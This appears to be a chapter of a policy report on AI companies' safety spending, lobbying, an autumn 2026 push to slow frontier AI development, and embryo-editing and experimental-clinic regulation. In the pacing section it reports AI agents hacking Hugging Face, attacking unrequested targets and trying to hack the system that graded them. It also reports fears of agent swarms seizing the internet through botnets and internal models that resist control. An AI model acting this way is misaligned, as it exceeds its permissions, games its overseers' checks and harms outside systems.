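AI companies do sometimes spend money on safeguards. To comply with its original policy, Anthropic developed classifiers, automatic filters that block content that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It began using these and other safeguards in May 2025, at what it called "reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top", in which competitors copy one another's safeguards.

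Anthropic also eased one of its requirements that month by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access, from the threats its new security standard had to withstand. It argued that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees able to steal one. The argument is reasonable, but the timing also fits a company that found the original standard too expensive.

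Companies have delayed releases as well. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company, while Claude came out the following March. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it needed more safety tests. The company could not have withdrawn the model once people had copies, so a mistake would have been more serious than usual. It released the model the next month.

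Both companies therefore resisted the pressure for a time, and at least Anthropic may have lost a great deal by doing so. However, outsiders usually hear of a delay only if the company announces it, and a company may blame safety for a delay that had some other cause. It may also delay a release to fix a dangerous fault and never tell anyone.

Safety budgets are hard to compare because companies rarely publish them and can define safety broadly. Anthropic plans new research on protecting its models from theft. It also plans to keep central records of its AI development and have its own AI search them for signs of danger. Such work probably costs more every year, but safety could still fall further behind as its budget grows. If a company doubles its safety budget while tripling its total budget, safety's share falls by a third.

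Customers also give AI companies a reason to be careful. Anthropic presents itself as the cautious company, and its annualized revenue grew from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by the following January. Its customers include the accounting firm KPMG, which has its own clients' secrets to protect and is making Claude available to more than 276,000 staff. The growth shows that a company can have a reputation for caution and still gain customers, but not that the reputation attracted them. Many may have chosen Claude because they found it good at writing code.

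Customers also pay mainly for safety that benefits them. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its records or invent figures, but it has much less reason to pay to reduce the risk that a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon.

### Lobbying and elections

A company can test its own products thoroughly and still use its profits to weaken the rules for everyone. Specialist AI companies quickly increased their federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, when OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic almost tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million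 in the third quarter alone.

Election spending was much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, their leaders and investors before the November elections. The money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that aimed to block state AI laws and defeat the lawmakers who proposed them. Anthropic has supported opposing groups that want stronger safeguards, so the $180 million includes spending on both sides.

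These sums are tiny compared with the cost of delay. In the earlier example, a month's delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $7.6 billion. A campaign that cost the whole $180 million would pay for itself if it had a 2.4 per cent chance of preventing that delay for even one such company. Lobbying against rules is also one of the few things that competitors can easily do together, because they all benefit when a law fails to pass.

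In Europe, a company's lobbying and governments' fear of falling behind both supported opposition to rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. France had proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to these models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) connects the change to Mistral, a French company founded in 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former government minister, warned that the law "could kill Mistral". The three governments also wanted European companies to have a place in the global AI race.

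Kraus attributes the retreat from safety rules partly to lobbying, but he gives more weight to the Trump administration and also mentions competition with China and growing evidence that AI is useful. The companies have not always won, either. The AI Act covers general-purpose models, and California and New York have passed laws that require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its voluntary policy helped inform such laws.

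Opposition to a particular law is also weak evidence of carelessness. A company might reasonably prefer one national law to fifty state laws, or think a bill would require useless paperwork. Opposing state laws without supporting any national rule to replace them is stronger evidence. In 2025, Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones in their place, which would have left developers with fewer limits.

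### Why the cause is hard to find

OpenAI's tests reportedly became shorter over two years as its rivals became stronger. During the same period, its revenue also grew, its staff gained experience, its tools improved and it began releasing models more often. Any of these changes could have shortened the tests. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without competitors, and every other leading AI developer has competitors too, so none can serve as a comparison.

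The available testimony is also selective. Testers who are unhappy with their schedule have more reason to speak to a newspaper than testers who are content. Executives may blame competitors for decisions they would have made anyway, because that is more comfortable than admitting they wanted the money.

But the possible causes predict different patterns. If better tools explain the shorter tests, companies should run at least as many tests as before and find no more faults after release than they used to. If rivalry explains them, testing time should shrink most when a competitor is about to release a similar model, and lengthen again when a company has a clear lead. If investors are the main cause, testing time should shrink before share offerings and financial results, whether or not a rival is close.

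To check this, researchers would need to know when testers received each model, which version they received, how much computing power they could use and when the company planned to release it. They could then compare each company's behaviour at different times, so that lasting differences between cautious and reckless companies wouldn't distort the result. The comparison could still mislead them if a technical advance reached several companies at once, leading them all to release new models in the same month and also making testing faster. Tests would then be shortest when rivals were closest, even if no company had skimped on testing.

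## The attempt to slow AI development in autumn 2026

AI companies often blame their rivals for their own speed. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American companies agreed in public that they should all slow down. Their actions over the next twelve weeks are a test of whether rivals who say they want a slower pace can achieve one.

### Coxon's warning and Amodei's plan

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, echoed the claim. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent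 but considered current models low-risk.

The warning came when politicians were ready to listen. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had just described users who asked Claude for help with research that could aid in building bioweapons. Congressional elections were less than two months away, and Berkowitz wrote that legislators had suddenly realised they could win votes by cracking down on AI.

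On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies improve their models more slowly, without halting training. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

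Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed one. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Supporters of racing say researchers learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones. Amodei agreed, but concluded that researchers now had systems worth studying and needed time to study them. He believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

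His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.
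3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators could let others check whether the company had slowed down, though they would not slow it down themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can hold back more easily when rivals quickly learn of hidden progress.

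Amodei also acknowledged a limit on how far American companies could slow down without China. If they gave up more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. Suppose the lead is six months and the American companies drop to three-quarters of the Chinese companies' speed. After two years they have made 18 months' progress and the lead is gone, so they have gained only six extra months. A gentler slowdown would use up the lead more slowly but could not gain more than six months.

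An American agreement alone could therefore provide the year or two Amodei wanted only if the American lead were at least that long. DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. The slowdown could last longer if Chinese companies depended on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. Amodei also wanted to protect the lead by keeping chip export controls and making it harder for rivals to train their models on American ones.

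### The other companies' replies

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". He had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. that companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz questioned whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant. Employees of the leading laboratories also discussed pacing in an open letter.

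Altman also told Fortune that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A private company can postpone a model without risking a fall in its price on the stock market. But OpenAI had already said in June that its listing "may be a while", so the delay did not begin with Amodei's essay. Private investors would expect growth too, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

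### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which had one page of text and one of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others use. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to use that same day.

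Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack other systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
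3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law, but it contains no penalties, new regulatory requirements or limits on the speed of development. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke the agreement would risk embarrassment and perhaps a harsher law later.

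The accord covers part of the first step in Amodei's plan and little of the rest. An outside auditor who visits to assess a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there every day. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In Gan's model, audits do not stop the race, which is another reason not to expect the accord to slow development.

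Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg, another signatory, used the same words, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and described it as one "that the whole industry could come to". To get every company to sign, the drafters may have had to leave out whatever any of them opposed. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

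OpenAI launched a range of products on the day of the signing, including a personal assistant, in an effort to make its AI more persistent and independent. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's prospectus had also just leaked. According to Basu, Reuters reported that the company had laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

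### Governments and the lead over China

The president could have asked Congress for a common rule, but he had already resisted calls for new safety laws. On the morning of the signing, he promised not to "stifle" a technology he expected to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Two weeks earlier, Sacks had argued that if American companies slowed down, less scrupulous adversaries would catch up.

In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) writes that the United States wanted a two-year lead before it would talk to China, although past arms control had succeeded only between equals. If he is right, the United States would have to speed up before it could negotiate a slowdown, and China would have less reason to sign the further it fell behind. Even so, during a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

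On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Beijing has little reason to accept a plan that asks China to slow down while the United States keeps both its lead and its export controls.

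Chinese commentators went further. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a Beijing research institute, said the leading companies were trying to turn a short-term technical advantage into "lasting institutional barriers". Another researcher, Liu Dian, argued that compliance costs would slow smaller competitors more than the companies that proposed the rules. The newspaper also promoted China's freely downloadable models as an alternative, so it had an interest in presenting American caution as a trick.

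Some official Chinese opinion took the danger seriously. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it weakens the argument that nobody in Beijing would discuss the danger.

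### Incumbents and investors

Some American critics shared the Chinese suspicion. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture, an idea associated with the economist George Stigler, happens when an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition. For example, an audit that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that brings in $100 million.

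That criticism is fair if a rule covers every developer. It is weaker if the rule covers only the most advanced models, because few small companies can afford to train them. Even so, holding developers to the same pace would keep the leading company ahead.

Global Times also listed Anthropic's recent contracts for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Anthropic was also paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month, so Musk's company was earning money from its rival's growth. Like any long lease on computing power, these contracts make a slowdown more expensive. They do not prove that Amodei was insincere, because a company that slows its research can still use the computers to serve customers.

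AI companies' shares fell in the days after the essay. Martin cites a forecast that AI investment would make up as much as 2.5 per cent of American economic output in 2027. A slowdown could therefore hurt the whole economy, which gives politicians as well as shareholders a reason to avoid one. Martin describes the companies as in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

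The timing of Anthropic's share offering also attracted suspicion. Amodei published his essay the day after Reuters reported that the company hoped to raise $100 billion. Zhang suggested that talk of a slowdown could make disappointing growth look like responsible leadership. This is possible, but a company about to sell shares would usually avoid telling buyers that its industry should slow down, especially if the news made similar companies' shares fall.

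### What had changed by December

Anthropic kept the promise it could carry out alone and began working with embedded evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. OpenAI also wanted to pace the frontier, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

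Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. On 9 November, eight weeks after the essay, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and had moved on to GPT-6.2 by late November. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba launched new models in October and November. In late October, American technology companies were still planning heavy spending on infrastructure.

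The available measurements do not show a slowdown either. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR also analysed OpenAI's records of pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting unseen text, and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

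These figures could hardly have shown a slowdown so soon. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 70 per cent in twelve weeks. If the companies had halved that rate on the day the essay appeared, time horizons would have grown by about 30 per cent. Only precise tests could tell these apart. The companies had also probably done much of the work on their autumn models before September.

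Public releases also do not reliably show how far development has advanced. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

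If a company kept a model internal, AI development would look slower to the public even if research continued as fast as before. Research might speed up if the company used the model to build the next one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but neither statement commits the companies to any change.

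On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who favour faster development. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures show that distrust had spread well beyond Anthropic's commercial rivals, but they are not evidence of what the company was doing internally.

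In his November essay, Amodei defended the company's strategy of leading the field to influence it. He wrote that he had asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This could work well for evaluators or published risk reports, which take up little of a rival's time. A slower pace is harder to spread this way because a rival that does not copy it gets ahead.

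On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improved itself without human direction. He said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these measures would limit the speed of AI development, though any later agreement that did would need independent checks.

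Public opinion gave politicians some reason to act. Most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published in October 2026. But people who thought so did not necessarily support any particular limit. They could still oppose a slowdown that would let China take the lead or reduce the value of their pensions.

### Sincerity, strategy or too little time

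If the companies sincerely wanted to slow down but could not trust one another, they would take any safety steps that didn't make them fall behind, and keep racing until a rule bound them all. Anthropic behaved much like this when it gave evaluators access, asked for a law limiting the speed of development, and released a new model in the meantime. Sacks's challenge cannot show whether a company is sincere, because in a prisoner's dilemma neither a sincere company nor an insincere one would slow down alone.

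Rivalry only partly explains the accord. Six company leaders met the president together and had about as good a chance to propose a common limit as they were likely to get, but they signed a text without one. Competition law may have discouraged them. Trump could have helped them overcome that obstacle, but he preferred the companies to police themselves. The government's wish to stay ahead of China was therefore at least as great an obstacle in September as the companies' distrust of one another.

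Strategic positioning better explains which measures the companies supported. Export controls and audits are easier for a leading American company to accept than the ban on its most advanced models that Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This would explain why executives who had long disagreed all endorsed a slowdown within nine hours.

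Commercial self-interest is a weaker explanation of what Amodei said about his own industry. A company that wanted only to keep its lead could have asked for audits and export controls without warning that AI might take over the internet. His proposed speed limit would also apply to Anthropic, although it would help preserve the company's position. A rule can improve safety and also benefit the company that proposes it, so the benefit to Anthropic does not establish his motive.

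The companies' motives may also differ, so it would be a mistake to judge their sincerity as a group. Amodei wrote two long essays and opened his company to evaluators, while Musk's endorsement was a few words on a social network he owns. OpenAI gave up a share offering for 2026 but gained time to raise money privately.

Twelve weeks of data could not reveal even a large change in the pace of development. The accord itself can already be judged, and its terms do not require anyone to slow down. If measurements for 2027 show a slowdown, investigators will have to check that the companies chose it, because shortages of chips or electricity would look much the same.

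Outsiders would learn more about the companies' motives if Congress considered a bill with a binding limit on the speed of AI development. Any leading company could comfortably support a limit that slowed everyone equally. If the front-runner supported a limit that slowed it the most, that would be much better evidence that it wanted to slow down.

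## Enhancement companies, permissive laws and what the public wants

The United States and many other countries prohibit companies from creating babies from edited embryos, whereas AI companies face few legal limits on how fast they can develop their models. The conduct of companies that want to create these babies therefore shows how profit, rivalry and appeals to liberty work against a stronger safeguard.

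An edit made early enough can reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. Companies could use the same tools to prevent a disease such as cystic fibrosis or to make a healthy child more intelligent. Most of these companies promise only to prevent disease.

### The embryo-editing companies

Four American start-ups announced plans or sought money between June 2025 and March 2026.

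| Company | Stated aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Preventing disease or enhancing traits | Closed in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics | Preventing disease | Closed within months of its launch |
| Preventive | Preventing disease | Raised about $30 million for research |
| Origin Genomics | Preventing disease | Launched in March 2026, for research only |

Bootstrap Bio was the most open about enhancement. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing* (2025) reported that the company's technology was meant to eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits. Manhattan Genomics, which the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched as "Manhattan Project", said it would not modify traits, according to the blog post *Cathy Tie, He Jiankui’s ex-wife, starts ‘Manhattan Project’ to make CRISPR babies* (2025). CRISPR is the standard gene-editing tool,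 and He Jiankui is the Chinese scientist who used it to make the first gene-edited babies. Both companies closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing.

Tie then founded Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. It plans to make editing more accurate, look for "off-target" edits in the wrong part of the genome, and reduce mosaicism, in which an edit reaches some of an embryo's cells but not others. Mosaicism makes safety testing hard because a clinic can remove only a few cells to test. If a tenth of the cells carry a harmful edit and the clinic tests five at random, it will miss the edit 59 per cent of the time.

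The company promises to proceed only once it meets safety thresholds, but its launch statement does not define them. In *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, the Center for Genetics and Society objects to Tie's description of the work as gene therapy, arguing that she is offering preventive medicine at best. The objection is fair, because a therapy treats someone who is already ill, and a patient with no other hope may reasonably accept risks that parents should not take with a future child.

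### How large is the market?

Manhattan Genomics hoped to turn embryo editing into a trillion-dollar business, according to the introduction to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Q&A* with Tie. If investors valued the company at 20 times its yearly sales, it would need $50 billion in sales a year to be worth that much. At $50,000 per baby, it would have to edit a million babies a year, out of the roughly 3.6 million Americans have.

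Severe inherited disease alone could not supply so many customers, because most couples at risk have the simpler option of testing their embryos and transferring a healthy one. If both parents carry one copy of the cystic fibrosis mutation, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of the disease, so a couple with five embryos has less than one chance in a thousand that all five are affected. Editing would mainly help couples with very few embryos and those whose embryos would all be affected, for instance because both parents have the disease.

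A company that wanted a much larger market would have to reduce the risk of common illnesses, such as heart disease, or sell enhancement. Reducing the risk of heart disease would still be prevention, so a company could reach a large market and keep a promise to avoid enhancement. But keeping that promise would lose the company more sales if editing became safe and parents began asking for taller or cleverer children.

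There are signs of rivalry too. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has said the time is right for "the defining company in the US" in this field, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley's race to produce genetically engineered humans*. He has held private dinners about heritable editing for scientists and possible investors. The Independent reports that he also invested in Preventive, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin. Tie told NPR that she wanted her company to be the one that did this "in the light", according to Michigan Public (2025).

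However, there is little evidence that these companies have made one another less careful. According to Business Standard (2025), Preventive says it will not begin human trials until it has established that editing is safe. No company is close to selling a product, so a lead of a few months matters little. The sums are also small compared with spending on AI. In 2026, five technology companies plan to spend $30 million about every 19 minutes on AI infrastructure and other capital projects.

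The companies mostly cite the suffering that inherited diseases cause and say little about morphological freedom, which does not cover changes to a child.

### What has held embryo editing back

American law blocks the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy. A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new medical technology on people, and federal law forbids the agency to accept applications involving heritable edits to embryos. The law does not stop privately funded scientists from editing embryos in a laboratory, as the law professor I. Glenn Cohen explained in an article carried by Jewish World Review.

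This ban has held so far, but it depends on a clause that Congress first added to a spending law in 2015 and has to renew every year. Some observers told NPR in 2025 that the rules could loosen because the Trump administration favoured deregulation and supported fertility treatment. Companies can also look abroad. Preventive considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the law reportedly permits such research.

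A separate rule, the Dickey-Wicker amendment of 1996, bars federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. This slows the science but also leaves more of it to private investors, who do not have to publish what they find.

Professional opinion is another obstacle. In 2025, three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide ban on heritable editing, according to *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, another article from the Center for Genetics and Society. The organisations, whose members include major biotechnology companies, cited safety, social and ethical risks, and a lack of medical need. They probably had a commercial reason too, since one badly harmed baby could turn the public against gene therapies for people who are already ill.

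Professional norms did not stop He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos to try to make them immune to HIV and had used them to start pregnancies. He had told some foreign scientists about his plans, and several advised against them, but none raised the alarm in public. According to *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025), a WIRED report on the Center for Genetics and Society's website, scientists objected that the technology was too new for human reproduction and that the edit amounted to enhancement.

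The objection that the edit was an enhancement is debatable. The embryos had no disease to correct, and the edit was meant to give them a resistance to HIV that most people lack. But vaccines also give healthy people resistance they were not born with, and most people call vaccination prevention. The safety objection applies either way. Fertility clinics could already help a father with HIV have a child without passing on the virus, so the children faced the risks of editing for very little medical benefit.

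The Chinese government charged him with illegal medical practice, and he served a three-year prison sentence. Implanting an edited embryo became a specific crime only afterwards, in 2021. Criminal law therefore punished him without preventing the births, though the sentence may have deterred others. By 2025 he planned to continue his research at a laboratory in Texas, where he could legally edit embryos with private money but could not use them to start a pregnancy. He said he did not want Silicon Valley investors because they were interested only in immortality.

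### Montana's experimental clinics

Adults who want experimental treatments for themselves have more options. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets people with life-threatening illnesses try some drugs that the FDA has not approved. Montana went further in 2023 by dropping the requirement that the patient be terminally ill. In 2025 it passed Senate Bill 535, which created licences for clinics that specialise in experimental treatments. Campaigners for longer lifespans supported the change. *Morals in medicine* (White, 2025) reports that the bill attracted venture capitalists and biotechnology companies from around the country, but that legislators in both parties were sceptical.

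The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Related to Experimental Treatments* (2025) covers treatments that have completed phase 1 of a clinical trial. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people and looks mainly for serious side effects and a tolerable dose, so it cannot show that a treatment works. Figures for 2011 to 2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, imply that only about 15 per cent of drugs that passed phase 1 were later approved. Most treatments that qualify for these clinics will therefore probably never be approved, because they do not work, are unsafe or lose their funding.

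The law does not limit the clinics to treating sick people. A patient must have evaluated the approved options, received a recommendation from a health care provider and given informed consent. But the consent form can refer to the patient's "desired health outcomes" instead of a disease, so a healthy person who wants to age more slowly or build more muscle could qualify.

Bodily liberty is much more prominent here than in embryo editing. The law bars state officials from blocking a patient's access to an experimental treatment but doesn't require anyone to supply one, which fits Sandberg's view of morphological freedom as a negative right. It departs from his argument by letting parents consent for a child.

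The law also contains a "health freedom and access requirement", under which each clinic must spend 2 per cent of its net profit on free treatment for Montana residents or on help with their insurance premiums.

Regulators have since proposed more safeguards. *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (2026), an alert from the law firm Duane Morris, describes 25 draft rules that the state published in April. An independent board, including a doctor, a researcher and an ethicist, would have to assess the risks before a clinic could treat anyone. Clinics would have to report harmful events to the state within five days, and the board would have to publish a yearly safety summary. The final rules were still pending in late May, so the clinics had not yet produced a useful record of benefit or harm.

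Some weaknesses would remain under the rules. Clinics could share a board or hire one from outside, and Duane Morris questions whether oversight would be consistent. Each patient's contract would also have to include the state's provisions on immunity from suit. Choi and colleagues use their model to recommend higher liability to discourage premature release, but immunity lowers liability.

Montana also cannot override federal law. A manufacturer that ships an unapproved drug into the state for a healthy customer may still break federal rules, which could leave licensed clinics with little to sell. Montana's law also doesn't help embryo-editing companies unless the state accepts a trial held abroad, because the FDA cannot authorise the phase 1 trial they would need. Origin Genomics, however, has an adviser who helped change state law on experimental therapies, and it hopes new legislation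 will let it offer mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases.

### Próspera's disputed zone

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, offers companies a more radical escape from ordinary regulation. It is a ZEDE, a zone with its own rules, courts and taxes. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article critical of the zones, reports that the Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of the scheme in 2012. Congress then removed four of the judges responsible and passed a similar plan. The financier Erick Brimen founded Próspera, and venture capital funds associated with the investor Peter Thiel and with Altman backed it.

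Businesses in Próspera can choose among several countries' regulations or propose their own. This has attracted people who want to slow ageing, including the organisers of Vitalia, a biotechnology project mentioned in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities*. One American start-up, Minicircle, has offered healthy customers there a gene therapy meant to build muscle and slow ageing, for about $25,000. Because this kind of enhancement involves consenting adults, it fits the libertarian argument much better than embryo editing does. But such sales produce poor evidence. Customers who pay that much will not accept a placebo, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of an improvement comes from the treatment rather than from exercise or expectation.

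In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court declared the legal basis of the country's self-governing zones (ZEDEs) unconstitutional (Reuters, *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional*, 2024). The zones were still legally void two years later, according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026). Próspera has carried on anyway. After the ruling, its technical secretary asked residents to sign an addition to their agreements that moved as many of the zone's functions as possible to private bodies under ordinary Honduran law (*A Letter from Próspera ZEDE's Technical Secretary Jorge Colindres*). In June 2026, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described the project as strengthening its hold on its territory. That September, Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council called for talks on the zones' future (Sarmiento, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para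 definir futuro de las ZEDE*, 2026).

The investors are also seeking $10.8 billion from Honduras at the World Bank's arbitration centre, over the repeal of the law that created the zones. That is more than a quarter of what the country produces in a year. Honduras withdrew from the centre in 2024, but a new president signed the centre's convention again in March 2026, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). The tribunal was still ruling on procedure that month.

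The claim shows how hard it can be to restore a safeguard after investors have relied on its absence. A government that loosens its rules for 50 years may have to pay to tighten them again, even if its own courts find that it had no power to loosen them. The court case was about sovereignty and the constitution, not whether treatments in Próspera are safe.

Places can compete for business as companies do, and each place with permissive laws makes bans elsewhere easier to evade. But Montana's draft rules do not seem part of a race to the bottom, perhaps because a state that wants to attract medical visitors also has to worry about the consequences if a patient dies.

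### What people say they would buy

None of these companies will earn much unless people want what they sell. Meyer and colleagues, in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), surveyed 6,823 Americans about ways to improve a child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges. One way was polygenic screening, in which a clinic scores embryos on many genetic variants and parents choose which to implant. Respondents imagined that they were already having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and that each service was free and safe.

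Thirty-eight per cent said they were more likely than not to use screening for this purpose, compared with 28 per cent for gene editing and 68 per cent for a course to prepare for the college entrance test. The researchers also told some respondents, chosen at random, that most people in their position used the service, and told others that few did. Those who believed that most people used it were more willing to use it themselves.

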